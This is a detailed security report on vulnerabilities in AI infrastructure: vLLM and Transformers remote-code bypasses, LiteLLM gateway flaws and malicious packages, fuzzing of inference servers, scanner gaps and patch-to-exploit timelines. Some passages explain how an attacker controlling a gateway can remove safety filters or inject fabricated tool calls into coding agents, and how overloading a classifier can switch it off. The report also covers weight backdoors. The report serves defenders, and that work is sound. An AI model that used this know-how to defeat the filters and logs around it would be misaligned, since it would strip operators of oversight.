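Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO image-recognition models, advised users who couldn't upgrade PyTorch to assess their own risk and load weights only from official, trusted sources (Ultralytics' *Community Notice*). This reduces the risk, but attackers can compromise official sources too. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on YOLO's own software that ran crypto-mining malware through two files that download and load models.

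### Code that ran despite a refusal

Like Transformers, vLLM has a trust_remote_code setting. Four flaws that became public between December 2025 and June 2026, three in vLLM and one in Transformers, let a repository's code run even if the user had refused permission.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Why the refusal had no effect | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | December 2025 | vLLM didn't check the setting when it loaded the configuration | vLLM 0.11.1 |
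| CVE-2026-22807 | January 2026 | vLLM didn't check it when choosing the code for a model | vLLM 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | March 2026 | Two of vLLM's own source files always gave permission | vLLM 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | June 2026 | Transformers took the setting from the downloaded configuration | Transformers 5.5.0 |

The first two flaws involve auto_map, an entry in config.json that names the Python code for a model and can point to a different repository. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66448* explains that an attacker could publish a repository whose configuration led vLLM to a second, malicious one. A user who inspected only the first would find no malicious code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) calls the flaw critical because it broke a documented safety boundary in a common loading function. This advisory appeared in Python's own advisory database in July 2026, seven months after the CVE.

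The fix for the first flaw left another route open. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) describes how vLLM also followed auto_map entries while working out which code a model needed. The malicious code ran as the server started, before it accepted any requests. The attacker only needed control over the repository or folder from which the server loaded the model, not access to its API.

The third flaw is in what the advisory calls "model implementation files", which are part of vLLM's source code and don't come from Hugging Face. In the files for Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, vLLM's developers had set trust_remote_code to true in the calls that load a vision model and an image processor. An attacker still needed the victim to load a malicious repository as one of those two architectures. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) notes that both earlier fixes were already in the code but didn't cover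 these calls.

Upgrading to 0.11.1 therefore fixed only the first flaw, and upgrading to 0.14.0 fixed the second but not the third. Maintainers of vLLM forks have to port all three fixes. The third flaw also has two identifiers. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) describes the same two files under a CVE published in May and names version 0.14.1, whereas OSV lists versions from 0.10.1 to 0.17.1. Someone who relied only on the later CVE could wrongly conclude that 0.15.0 was safe.

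The Transformers flaw let an attacker supply both the code and the permission to run it. When loading a LightGlue model, Transformers read the value of trust_remote_code from the downloaded config.json and applied it to a component inside the model, so the attacker only had to set it to "true" in that file. NVD lists version 5.2.0 as affected, while Checkmarx's *Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* lists all versions before 5.5.0.

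Refusing remote code is still worthwhile because it blocks a repository's code wherever the software applies the setting. But the setting doesn't isolate the program from the rest of the computer, so it makes sense to try unfamiliar models on a machine without valuable files or access keys.

### Copied model code and pinned revisions

Developers writing code for a new model design often start by copying the code for a similar design from Transformers. The copy in the model repository then doesn't receive later fixes to the original.

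In a hypothetical example, a lab copies a model's code from Transformers into its own repository in January and changes how the model handles long texts. In March, the Transformers developers fix a security flaw in the original. Users who upgrade Transformers still run the lab's vulnerable copy, because the repository's configuration points to it. The lab ports the fix in May. Users who load the newest revision then get it, but a user who pinned a revision in February keeps the flaw until they change the pin.

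A scanner that checks package versions would detect only the repaired Transformers. If someone fine-tunes the laboratory's model and publishes the result with the same Python file, that creates another copy to fix. Nguyen and colleagues searched for models by name and didn't compare the Python code in different repositories, so their results don't show how often this happens.

Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning a revision. A publisher, or an attacker who takes over the publisher's account, can replace the files in a repository at any time. Pinning to a commit identifier keeps the files as they were when the user reviewed them, including any flaws. If the publisher later replaces a pickle checkpoint with safetensors, for example, a user with an old pin continues to load the pickle file.

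Until version 0.22.0, vLLM didn't fully respect these pins. An operator could pin a revision and still get code, image processors or some weights from the repository's default revision, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), which scores the flaw 6.5. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* describes a case in which a pinned copy of the speech model Kimi-Audio could load unpinned weights for its audio component. An attacker who later gained control of the repository could have changed that component without changing the revision the operator had reviewed.

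### Where flagged models turn up

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to models after a security scanner flags them. They used the Insights DB, a public database from the security company Protect AI, whose scan results also appear on Hugging Face. As of January 2026, the database listed 16,977 models flagged for three kinds of threat: code that could run when the model is loaded, code that could run when it is used, and hidden changes to its structure that alter its answers to certain inputs.

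The researchers then searched for the models' names in public code and followed their links to fine-tuned models.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Fine-tuned descendants on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants |
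| Spaces, applications hosted by Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

These counts show that people still refer to flagged models, but a reference isn't necessarily a security problem. The most common name, with 976 references, belongs to a Hugging Face test model that developers mostly use in automated tests. For a closer analysis, the researchers kept only Python files that weren't tests, which left 1,156 files in 817 of the original 5,040 repositories.

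The study's main example is distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. It appears in 449 GitHub repositories, including activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. The study presents this as production software directly using a vulnerable model. But the activepieces file it cites is written in TypeScript, and pickle is a Python format, so the file probably sends text to a hosted copy of the model rather than loading the weights itself. In that case, malicious code in the weights would run on the hosting server, not on the activepieces user's machine.

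The package figure is also indirect, because it counts packages, mostly container images, from projects that mention a flagged model somewhere in their code. A given package may not contain or load the model. A Space that loads an unsafe file is a more direct risk, because the file's code runs on the server of an application that strangers can use.

The flags come from automated scans. Nguyen and colleagues call the models vulnerable and at one point refer to "confirmed malicious artifacts", but they report no manual check of the files and acknowledge that the labels may be unreliable. The study is better evidence of how widely flagged models are used than of how many malicious models attackers have planted.

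### How developers load them

The study also found 554 places where Python code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its flaw. In 553 of them, the code lacked a suitable safeguard or had turned one off. Separately, the programs turned on trust_remote_code in 48 places. None of the recurring code patterns included a check of where the model came from, such as verifying a file's cryptographic hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does).

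The figure of 553 is uncertain because it includes calls where the developer left out a setting. A call to torch.load that doesn't set weights_only is unrestricted in PyTorch 2.5.1 but restricted in 2.6.0. A repository may also hold the same weights in both pickle and safetensors formats, and a program that doesn't specify a format may load the safetensors file, which is safe. The researchers read the programs' code without running it, so they couldn't tell which PyTorch version or file each program would use.

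Even so, the result suggests that developers mostly rely on the default settings. Safer defaults in a few shared loading functions could therefore protect many projects. The researchers also recommend this, because programs built on different frameworks often call the same Hugging Face download functions.

### Do fine-tuned models inherit the flaw?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models can inherit vulnerabilities through fine-tuning, and that this can greatly increase the impact of a single vulnerable model. Their figures give this only limited support. Of the 3,765 flagged models that name a parent, only 57 (1.5%) have a parent that is also flagged. The flaws in the other 3,708 probably came from somewhere else, such as the format in which the fine-tuned model was saved. However, some of their parents may be unsafe but unflagged, because the scanner missed the problem or never checked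 them.

Models fine-tuned from flagged ones seem more likely to be flagged themselves. Of the 419 such models, 43 (10.3%) are flagged, compared with what seems to be around 1% of all Hugging Face models (16,977 of more than two million). This is compatible with the 1.5% figure because only 136 flagged models have any known descendants, so inheritance could account for only a small share of all flagged models.

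The two counts, 57 and 43, should be about the same, because a flagged model with a flagged parent is also a flagged descendant of a flagged model. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could be due to incomplete records of which model came from which.

A higher rate among descendants also doesn't show that fine-tuning passes on malicious code. A fine-tuning program normally loads the parent's weights, changes them and saves them in a new file. Malicious instructions in the parent's pickle file would run when the program loaded it, but they aren't part of the weights and normally wouldn't appear in the new file. The file format often does carry over, because people working with the same kind of model tend to use the same tools.

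The descendants of distilbert-student fit this explanation. Only 4 of its 24 fine-tuned versions use safetensors, while the others kept the older format. The scanner had not checked most of them. Several had warnings about their pickle files, but a warning doesn't prove that a file contains malicious code, let alone the same code as the parent. To test inheritance, researchers would need to compare the flagged instructions in the parent's and descendant's files and check how often similar models with safe parents are flagged.

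### Three harms involving weights

The flaws in this section let code run when someone loads a model. An attacker could then steal or alter weights, but those are separate harms with different remedies.

An attacker can supply a malicious model file or repository that runs code on the machine of whoever loads it. That code can do anything the loading program can, such as stealing access keys or installing other software. Using the safetensors format removes the danger from the weights file, and refusing remote code should block the repository's Python code. If malicious code has already run, upgrading the loader won't remove anything that code left behind.

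The second harm is the theft of private weights. An attacker who can run code on an inference server, whether through a malicious model or a flaw like ShadowMQ, can usually copy the weights stored there, and patching the server later doesn't undo the theft. Storing the weights as safetensors wouldn't prevent this, because the format doesn't encrypt them. None of the vLLM advisories reports such a theft, but the flaws they describe would make one possible. Large models have some protection because an operator may notice or block the transfer. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, for example, takes up 140 GB.

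In the third harm, the attacker changes the weights so that the model behaves differently. One form is a backdoor, which makes a model give a chosen answer when its input contains a particular phrase or image pattern. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* gives the example of an authentication system that lets in anyone who uses a secret input. The altered weights contain no code, so they can be stored in a valid safetensors file and loaded with every safety setting on. Pinning a revision or checking a file hash can show that the weights haven't changed since publication, but not that they were safe when published.

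The study of flagged models barely covers this third harm. Its backdoor category covers hidden changes to a model's structure, and it excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the training data. None of the 289 models in its detailed analysis of loading code was flagged for a backdoor, but that doesn't show that their weights were sound.

An attacker who runs malicious code on a training server could also alter a model before its developers save it. The developers might then publish the altered weights in a safe format. Users could load the model without running any malicious code, but they would still get the altered weights. To repair the model, the developers would have to restore a copy of the weights from before the attack or train the model again.

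## LiteLLM, vLLM and model scanners: safety checks that rest on shared code

Companies put safety checks around a model to stop harmful requests, unsafe files and unauthorized users. Many of these checks run on the same open-source code as the model they protect. A flaw in that code can disable a check, and sometimes the system it protects at the same time.

### The path of a request

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on its own servers. A user's message first reaches an LLM gateway such as LiteLLM, which checks the sender's access key. Then an input filter looks for harmful requests, an inference server such as vLLM runs the model, an output filter checks the answer, and a log records the exchange. A filter can be a list of forbidden words or a safety classifier, which is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A classifier also needs an inference server, and the company may well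 use the same software to run the classifier and the chatbot's model.

| Stage | Safety check | How a fault in shared code could defeat it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Access keys and user permissions | A stranger gets in, or an ordinary user gains extra powers | Attackers have exploited such flaws |
| Input filter | Rules or a classifier for requests | Someone who controls the gateway removes the filter | Inferred from the design |
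| Inference server | The model's training to refuse | The server mixes up stored data, so the model calculates with wrong numbers | Wrong answers reported in maths tests, cause disputed; effect on refusals inferred |
| Output filter | Rules or a classifier for answers | The gateway alters an answer after the check, or the classifier gives a wrong verdict | Altered answers demonstrated; wrong verdicts inferred |
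| Log | A record for later review | Someone who controls the gateway changes or deletes it | Inferred from the design |

The repair depends on how the check failed. If an attacker takes over the gateway and switches off a filter, the filter's code is still sound, and the company has to regain control of the gateway and turn the filter back on. It is harder to notice when a filter receives the wrong data, because the filter seems to be working but might approve one text while the user receives another.

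A check can also have the same flaw as the system it protects. If a chatbot and its safety classifier run on separate servers with the same faulty version of vLLM, an attacker who can crash one can probably crash the other. If each server had, for example, a 1% chance of failing in a given week and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing in the same week would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If one shared flaw caused all the failures and always hit both servers, the chance would be 1%, a hundred times higher.

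### LiteLLM's flaws in 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway that connects applications to more than 100 model providers, according to The Hacker News (2026). It holds a company's access keys for those providers, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can steal the keys and read every prompt and answer passing through. Infosecurity Magazine reports almost 100,000 downloads a month, while ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports 97 million, a roughly thousandfold difference that looks like a mistake in the units.

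CISA added at least three LiteLLM flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2026.

| Flaw | Became public | What an attacker could do | Added by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | April | Read and possibly change the gateway's database | 8 May |
| CVE-2026-42271 | April | Run commands on the gateway's machine | 8 June |
| Apparently CVE-2026-59822 | July | Use the gateway's MCP tools with an invented key | 2 September |

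The first of these was in the code that checks access keys. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, explains that this code was open to SQL injection, which gave outsiders a way into the database. Attackers were using the flaw within days of disclosure. According to NVD, CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) describes how, after LiteLLM rejected a key, a fallback step in its MCP code could replace the failed result with an empty user record and let the request continue. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports CISA's September listing of the flaw.

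### CVE-2026-42271 and the Starlette flaw

Some MCP servers are local programs that the gateway starts with a command. LiteLLM let users test such a server before saving it, and the test ran the command given in the server's settings. According to the advisory quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, LiteLLM checked for a valid key but not for the user's role, so anyone with an ordinary key could run commands on the gateway's machine.

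LiteLLM's maintainers fixed this in version 1.83.7 by restricting the test to administrators. The fix must have come out by 4 May, because the advisory record in GCVE's *GHSA-v4p8-mg3p-g94g* (2026), last modified that day, links to the release. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) dates the fix to 8 May.

An attacker seemed to need a key until CVE-2026-48710 became public on 26 May. The flaw is in Starlette, the Python web framework that LiteLLM uses to handle requests. Starlette didn't properly validate the Host header, the part of a request that names the site it is meant for. This could let an attacker get past the access checks of a program built on Starlette. LiteLLM's check depended on the faulty code, although its developers hadn't written that code.

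Horizon3.ai, a security-testing company, combined the two flaws in tests and ran commands on a LiteLLM gateway without having a key. Horizon3.ai rated the combination 10.0. It affects gateways running LiteLLM 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 with Starlette 1.0.0 or earlier, and the company recommends updating both. Updating only Starlette leaves the LiteLLM flaw, which any employee with a key can exploit. A team that updates only LiteLLM should check its Starlette version, because LiteLLM 1.83.7 came out before the Starlette flaw was public.

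CISA has since listed the Starlette flaw as exploited too, according to Security Arsenal's *CISA KEV Alert* (2026). The two listings show that attackers used each flaw, but not that they used them together. In June, Help Net Security found no confirmation of combined attacks, and the attackers who later exploited Starlette may have targeted other software.

### A guardrail feature that could run any code

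LiteLLM lets administrators write custom guardrails, Python code that runs inside the gateway and checks each request. This feature had a vulnerability (CVE-2026-40217). According to AI Beat (2026), LiteLLM ran the code with too few restrictions, so a guardrail could do anything the gateway could do.

Obsidian Security found two other flaws that let a default low-privilege account gain administrator access, so an attacker doesn't have to start as a trusted administrator to write guardrails. It gave the three flaws a combined rating of 9.9. The Hacker News reports that version 1.83.14, released on 2 May, contains the complete set of fixes.

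Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* also demonstrates how an attacker who controls the gateway can insert tool calls to compromise downstream coding agents such as Claude Code. A tool call is normally a model's request to run a command or edit a file, but here the gateway fabricated it. A filter run by the model's provider probably wouldn't catch this, because the gateway can alter an answer after it leaves the provider. This is an inference from the order of the stages, and the researchers' summary doesn't mention a test against such a filter.

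### The October disclosures

On 13 October 2026 the security company Check Point published details of two more flaws. CVE-2026-35029 let any user change the gateway's settings, read its files and run code. CVE-2026-59823 let any user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to a server of their choice and capture the provider keys in those requests.

The first flaw had been public for six months, since Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in LiteLLM* (2026) described it on 7 April. The fixes were not new either, because ITPro gives the repaired version as 1.83.9, which was presumably released before version 1.83.14 on 2 May.

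PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)* says the first flaw affects versions before 1.83.0, whereas the October reports say both flaws affect versions before 1.83.9. Someone who read only PointGuard AI's page might upgrade only to 1.83.0 and still have the second flaw. Even 1.83.9, the minimum in the October reports, lacks part of the fix for Obsidian's three flaws.

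CVE-2026-35029 also looks like the most direct way to switch off a filter, if the filter is one of the settings a user can change. Neither ITPro nor Infosecurity Magazine reports that anyone did this.

### Malicious packages in March

On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python package index. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before the index quarantined them. The packages searched for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a domain made to look like LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to the index, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malicious code also spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers.

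LiteLLM's maintainers suspect that the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner they used when building new releases. Attackers had compromised Trivy and reportedly used stolen credentials to access LiteLLM's publishing system. The maintainers said in their last update that the cause was still under investigation.

The March attack was deliberate tampering, and it harmed people who installed the newest version, whereas an inherited flaw mostly harms people with old copies. The attacker didn't change the source code on GitHub, so forks didn't pick up the malicious code, and reading the repository wouldn't have revealed it. To check earlier releases, the maintainers compared 20 published packages with the corresponding source code. They found no sign of tampering, and an outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed the result (LiteLLM).

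Pinning dependencies protected users from the malicious LiteLLM releases in March. LiteLLM's official container image pins its dependencies and was unaffected, while a project that installed LiteLLM indirectly, for example through an agent framework, could have received a malicious version. The maintainers advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until a verified release was available. But 1.82.6 contains CVE-2026-42271, a flaw that became public a month later and that attackers went on to exploit. A team that followed the advice and then forgot about the pin would have avoided the malicious packages but kept this flaw.

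### LiteLLM inside other products

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42271* names two of the company's products that include LiteLLM, Ansible Automation Platform and OpenShift AI. Customers who bought either product may never have chosen LiteLLM or seen its name. Red Hat published a notice, but customers of a smaller supplier may have to ask whether its products include LiteLLM.

Checking for an embedded copy is also difficult. LiteLLM's maintainers suggest a command that shows the installed version, but it checks only one Python environment, and a product that runs in a container has its own. A scanner that can look inside the container may find LiteLLM by its package name, though renamed copies and backported fixes can still produce wrong results. Starlette must be checked for too, because LiteLLM uses it.

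Even a confirmed copy isn't necessarily open to attack. If developers use LiteLLM as a library inside their own program without running the gateway, outsiders can't reach the test feature behind CVE-2026-42271. But version 1.82.8, one of the malicious packages, could steal secrets from a program that never ran the gateway, because it included a type of file that Python processes whenever it starts.

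### GRIEF: testing how a server handles many users

An inference server processes requests in batches and may reuse intermediate results stored in its KV cache when prompts begin with the same text. One user's request should still not affect another user's answer.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested this with a tool called GRIEF. A fuzzer generates large numbers of varied inputs and watches for failures. Most fuzzers vary one input at a time, but GRIEF varies a whole timetable of requests:

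1. It creates a schedule that records what each client sends, when they send it and whether they cancel.
2. It changes the timing, adds or removes events, or joins parts of several schedules.
3. It runs the new schedule on a live server and watches for crashes, long delays and odd answers.
4. It replays suspicious schedules under controlled conditions to see whether the problem is real.

The replay is necessary because small rounding differences can change a model's answer even on a healthy server. GRIEF finds the first token where the original and replayed answers differ, then compares how likely the replay considers each one:

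Δ = log p(replayed token) − log p(original token)

If Δ is small and the original token is among the most likely candidates, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near tie. In an invented example, the original answer was 63 and the replayed answer is 87. If the replay gives 87 a probability of 0.40 and 63 a probability of 0.38, Δ is about 0.05 and rounding could explain the change. If 63 has a probability of only 0.001, Δ is about 6, and something probably went wrong on the server.

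### What GRIEF found

The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each. According to Brachfeld (2026) of the University of Maryland, they had found 16 vulnerabilities by July 2026; developers had confirmed 10 of the 16, and four had CVE identifiers. The May paper reports 15 findings and two CVEs, though its breakdown by type adds up to only 13.

| Type of failure | Findings | Confirmed | Example |
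|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data or poor separation between users | 7 | 7 | One request changes the answer to another |
| Severe slowdown | 4 | 2 | One client stops others from getting answers |
| Crash or freeze | 2 | 1 | A mix of valid requests stops the server |

To test the first type, Zhao and colleagues gave school maths problems to an eight-billion-parameter model on a vLLM server. They ran each problem alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the bug. In one problem, a mother receives three batches of baby clothes, 87 items in all. The model answered 87 in all ten trials when the problem ran alone, and 63 in all ten trials with the triggering request, leaving out the first 24 items. The wrong answer was fluent, and the server reported no error.

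The attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer the model gave. Three unrelated trigger texts produced exactly the same corrupted output, which suggests that the trigger text didn't leak into the answer. Brachfeld, however, reports that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. The tests in the May paper don't show this, so Brachfeld may be referring to a different or later finding.

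The slowdown affected eight clients that normally received the first token of an answer in about 12 milliseconds. While a ninth client spent 47 minutes repeating one kind of valid request, one at a time, only 16 of the other clients' requests got a first token, typically after 19 seconds. Service returned to normal when the ninth client stopped. In SGLang, GRIEF took about two minutes to find a combination of valid requests that crashed the server.

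### A disputed vulnerability

The bug in the maths tests is CVE-2026-7141, and its record is now marked as disputed. GCVE (2026) includes the objection that vLLM may simply group simultaneous requests differently, which changes the order of some calculations and therefore the rounding. According to the record, the proposed patch didn't fix the problem, but GitLab lists version 0.19.1 as fixed.

The researchers have some good evidence against the rounding explanation. Answers stayed the same when the problem ran beside a normal request, and GRIEF is designed to dismiss near ties. But the trigger may have produced a different grouping than the normal request did, and the paper doesn't give the probabilities for the wrong answers it shows. Rounding could also produce the same wrong answer every time if the grouping stayed the same.

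Repeating the maths tests with vLLM's VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT setting on could settle much of this, because the setting keeps results the same however the server groups requests. If the wrong answers persisted, grouping would be a poor explanation. Zhao and colleagues don't report trying this. Until someone does, the maths results are evidence that other people's requests can change an answer, but it is uncertain whether a security flaw is responsible.

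### What this would mean for a safety classifier

GRIEF's tests didn't include a safety classifier, so any effect on one is an inference. A classifier's verdict may be a single word, which leaves fewer places for an error than a long maths solution, but changing that word from "unsafe" to "safe" reverses the verdict. The attacker would struggle to exploit this reliably, because they can't choose which request the fault affects or what the corrupted output will be.

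A classifier could also fail to give a clear verdict. In one maths test, the model reached the right answer, 20, then kept rechecking its work until it hit the length limit. The scoring program took the last number, 40, as the answer. A filter that searches a classifier's reply for a label could make a similar mistake.

A slow or crashed classifier gives no verdict, and the effect depends on what the company decided in advance. If the application blocks unchecked messages, users lose service but harmful answers don't get through. If it lets them through to keep the service running, one client who slows the classifier could in effect switch off the filter for everyone. If a server gave the classifier another user's text, the application would apply the verdict to the wrong message, even if the classifier judged the text correctly.

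Running the classifier on a separate server would prevent the chatbot's users from disturbing it through shared memory or batches, but it wouldn't remove a flaw that both servers have. Using a different inference engine for the classifier would help with that, though there would then be two engines to patch. vLLM and SGLang may not be different enough, because SGLang's developers adapted some of their code from vLLM.

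### Picklescan and the limits of a second scan

Picklescan is an open-source tool that looks for dangerous instructions in pickle files without running them. Hugging Face has used it to check uploaded models. In 2025 the security companies Sonatype and JFrog disclosed a total of seven flaws in picklescan. Some came from an incomplete list of dangerous functions, the same weakness as in SGLang's SafeUnpickler. Others arose because picklescan could skip or fail to read a file that PyTorch would still load.

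In each of these flaws, a check works from wrong or incomplete data. The flaws also show a drawback of keeping a check separate from the system it protects. A scanner that shared PyTorch's file-reading code would be more likely to read a file the way PyTorch does, but it would also share any flaws in that code.

Scanners have also missed malicious code outside laboratory tests. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported that Hugging Face's scanning had not marked two models containing malicious code as unsafe. The models looked more like trials of a technique than a working attack campaign, and Hugging Face removed them.

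If a company downloads a model that Hugging Face has checked with picklescan and scans it again with the same version, the second scan will miss whatever the first one missed. A scanner with different code has a better chance of catching it, and safetensors files avoid the problem.

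## Closing the gap between a fix and its copies

Attackers exploited one of LiteLLM's flaws within days of its disclosure. The first recorded attack on LMDeploy, another piece of AI software, came about half a day after the warning reached GitHub's main list. That leaves very little time to find and repair a vulnerable copy.

### The attack on LMDeploy

LMDeploy is an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory that can run models that read images. When a user sent it an image's web address, it fetched whatever was there without checking where the address led. An outsider could therefore make it send requests to internal systems, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. The Hacker News (2026) gives the severity of this flaw, CVE-2026-33626, as 7.5.

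Shortly after the advisory came out, the security company Sysdig set up a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks, with a vulnerable version of LMDeploy. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Time in April 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April, 15:09 | An advisory appears in LMDeploy's own repository |
| 20 April, 21:16 | NVD creates its entry |
| 21 April, 15:04 | GitHub publishes the advisory in its main list |
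| 22 April, 03:35 | Someone attacks the decoy |

Sysdig counts 12 hours and 31 minutes of warning, starting from the advisory's appearance on the main list. It ignores the earlier advisory in LMDeploy's own repository because advisories in individual repositories are hard to search. An attacker watching that repository would have had about three and a half days. Most operators probably rely on the main lists, though, so the shorter figure is a fair measure of the warning they had.

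The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, trying to reach cloud credentials, databases and other internal services. No exploit code was public at the time, but the advisory named the vulnerable file and described the missing check. Sysdig argues that a language model could turn such a detailed advisory into an attack, but gives no evidence that this attacker used a model.

Attackers targeted a decoy running LMDeploy even though the project had fewer than 8,000 stars on GitHub, far fewer than vLLM, so operators of lesser-known software can't count on being overlooked. One attack isn't enough to tell how soon attackers usually arrive, but if they came as quickly elsewhere, even a company that upgraded within a week would be too late.

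### Turning patches into attacks

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's models could write attacks from security fixes published by Mozilla and Microsoft. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, produced working attacks for 8 of 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 8 of 21 in the Windows kernel. Its first Firefox attack took just under an hour, and the Windows attacks cost about $2,000 each. In a 2020 analysis the paper cites, 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

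Anthropic's publicly available models did much worse, even with their safeguards off. The best of them managed two Firefox attacks and none on Windows. The Firefox tests ran only the JavaScript engine, not a full browser. A real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection.

None of the tests involved AI frameworks. Attacks on these frameworks may well be easier to write, because an attacker doesn't have to corrupt memory to exploit a flaw like LMDeploy's or an unsafe use of pickle.

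A fix helps attackers because it usually changes only a few lines, and the added check often shows what kind of input triggers the flaw. Users of the upstream project can install the fix, but a fork's users have to wait until the fork adopts it. Meanwhile, attackers can find the fork by searching public code for the old lines.

Keeping quiet about a fix doesn't help much if the code is public. Mozilla's fixes were in its public source code for a median of 19 days before Firefox users could install them. Fork maintainers need the technical details of a flaw to recognise it in their own code. Attackers can increasingly get those details from the patch, so an upstream advisory that omits them probably does fork maintainers more harm than good.

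### What each remedy can reach

The remedies on offer work for different kinds of copy, and they shorten different stages of exposure.

| Remedy | Copies it can reach | What it shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency alerts | Dependencies and pinned versions | Noticing |
| Software bill of materials | Dependencies, pinned versions, and vendored copies that the inventory lists | Noticing |
| Record of origin | Forks, vendored copies and copied files, if someone kept the record | Noticing |
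| Clone detection | Forks, vendored source code and copied files, with or without a record | Noticing |
| Maintained release branch | Pinned versions, and forks or vendored copies of that release | Porting |
| Automated backport | Any copy whose source code someone can change | Porting |
| Network isolation | Any running copy that attackers reach over a network | Nothing, but it lowers the risk in the meantime |

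None of them installs the fix on an operator's machine.

### Alerts, inventories and records of origin

Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot and OSV-Scanner work well for ordinary and pinned dependencies and need little attention once set up. But they can't flag a flaw until it is listed in the database they use. A tool that relied on GitHub's main list could not have flagged the LMDeploy flaw until three days after the first advisory.

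A software bill of materials can help customers as well as developers. A company that has bought a product containing LiteLLM can search the supplier's inventory on the day a flaw is disclosed, without waiting for the supplier to work out whether the product is affected. For this to work, the inventory has to include vendored copies and record where they came from, as Rasheed and colleagues' test with Log4j showed.

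Developers can record the exact origin of copied code with a Software Hash Identifier (SWHID), an international standard since 2025. Lefeuvre and colleagues explain that Software Heritage uses SWHIDs to label commits and other pieces of source code. The note "Adapted from vLLM" in SGLang's copied file identifies the source project, but not which version the developers copied. If the note also included the vLLM commit, a tool could check whether that commit was vulnerable, much as the Software Heritage study did for forks.

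A developer copying a file can easily add an identifier for the original. Years later, after the file has changed and the developer has left, finding the original may require comparing code.

### Finding copied code with VulCoCo

Bui, Tun and colleagues (2025), in *VulCoCo*, describe a method for finding functions that still have a known flaw after someone has copied and edited them. It works like this:

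1. Collect functions with known flaws, along with their repaired versions. The researchers used 9,539 such pairs.
2. Split the target projects into functions, then remove comments and standardise the spacing.
3. Turn each function into an embedding and pick out those that closely resemble a vulnerable function.
4. Discard any that are closer to the repaired version.
5. Show a language model the vulnerable function, the repaired function and the candidate, and ask whether the candidate has the same flaw.

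Steps 3 and 4 keep a candidate c only if it passes two tests:

sim(c, v) > t and sim(c, v) ≥ sim(c, f)

Here v is the vulnerable function, f is the repaired one, sim is the similarity between two embeddings, and t is a threshold the researchers choose. If t were 0.85, for example, a candidate that scored 0.93 against the vulnerable function and 0.90 against the repaired one would go on to the language model. A candidate that scored 0.91 and 0.95 would pass the first test but fail the second, so it has probably been repaired already. The second test is necessary because a fix may change only a line or two, so a plain search for similar code would return many safe copies.

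One of the copies VulCoCo found was in radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. Its developers had taken a function from a program called file, renamed it and reformatted it. The copy still had a flaw with an identifier from 2015.

To compare VulCoCo with earlier tools, the researchers made 1,000 artificial copies with varying amounts of editing. On average, 68% of VulCoCo's first five results were correct, against 32% for the best earlier tool. However, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 800 of the copies and also judged candidates in step 5, which may have made the test easier for VulCoCo.

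The results on ten real projects are more informative.

| Tool | Real vulnerable copies | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulCoCo | 127 | 98 | 56% |
| ReDeBug | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| FIRE | 17 | 0 | 100% |
| MOVERY | 11 | 12 | 48% |

VulCoCo found over seven times as many vulnerable copies as FIRE, but it also raised 98 false alarms that someone had to read and reject. Bui and colleagues had no independent list of every vulnerable copy in the ten projects, so the 100% detection rate they report means only that the other tools found none that VulCoCo missed.

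Some false alarms arose because the method analyses one function at a time. In the graphics editor Aseprite, it flagged a function that resembled one with a known flaw. That flaw was a wrong data type, which is hard to recognise as a security problem without seeing the rest of the program. The language model instead described a plausible-sounding flaw unrelated to the original fix.

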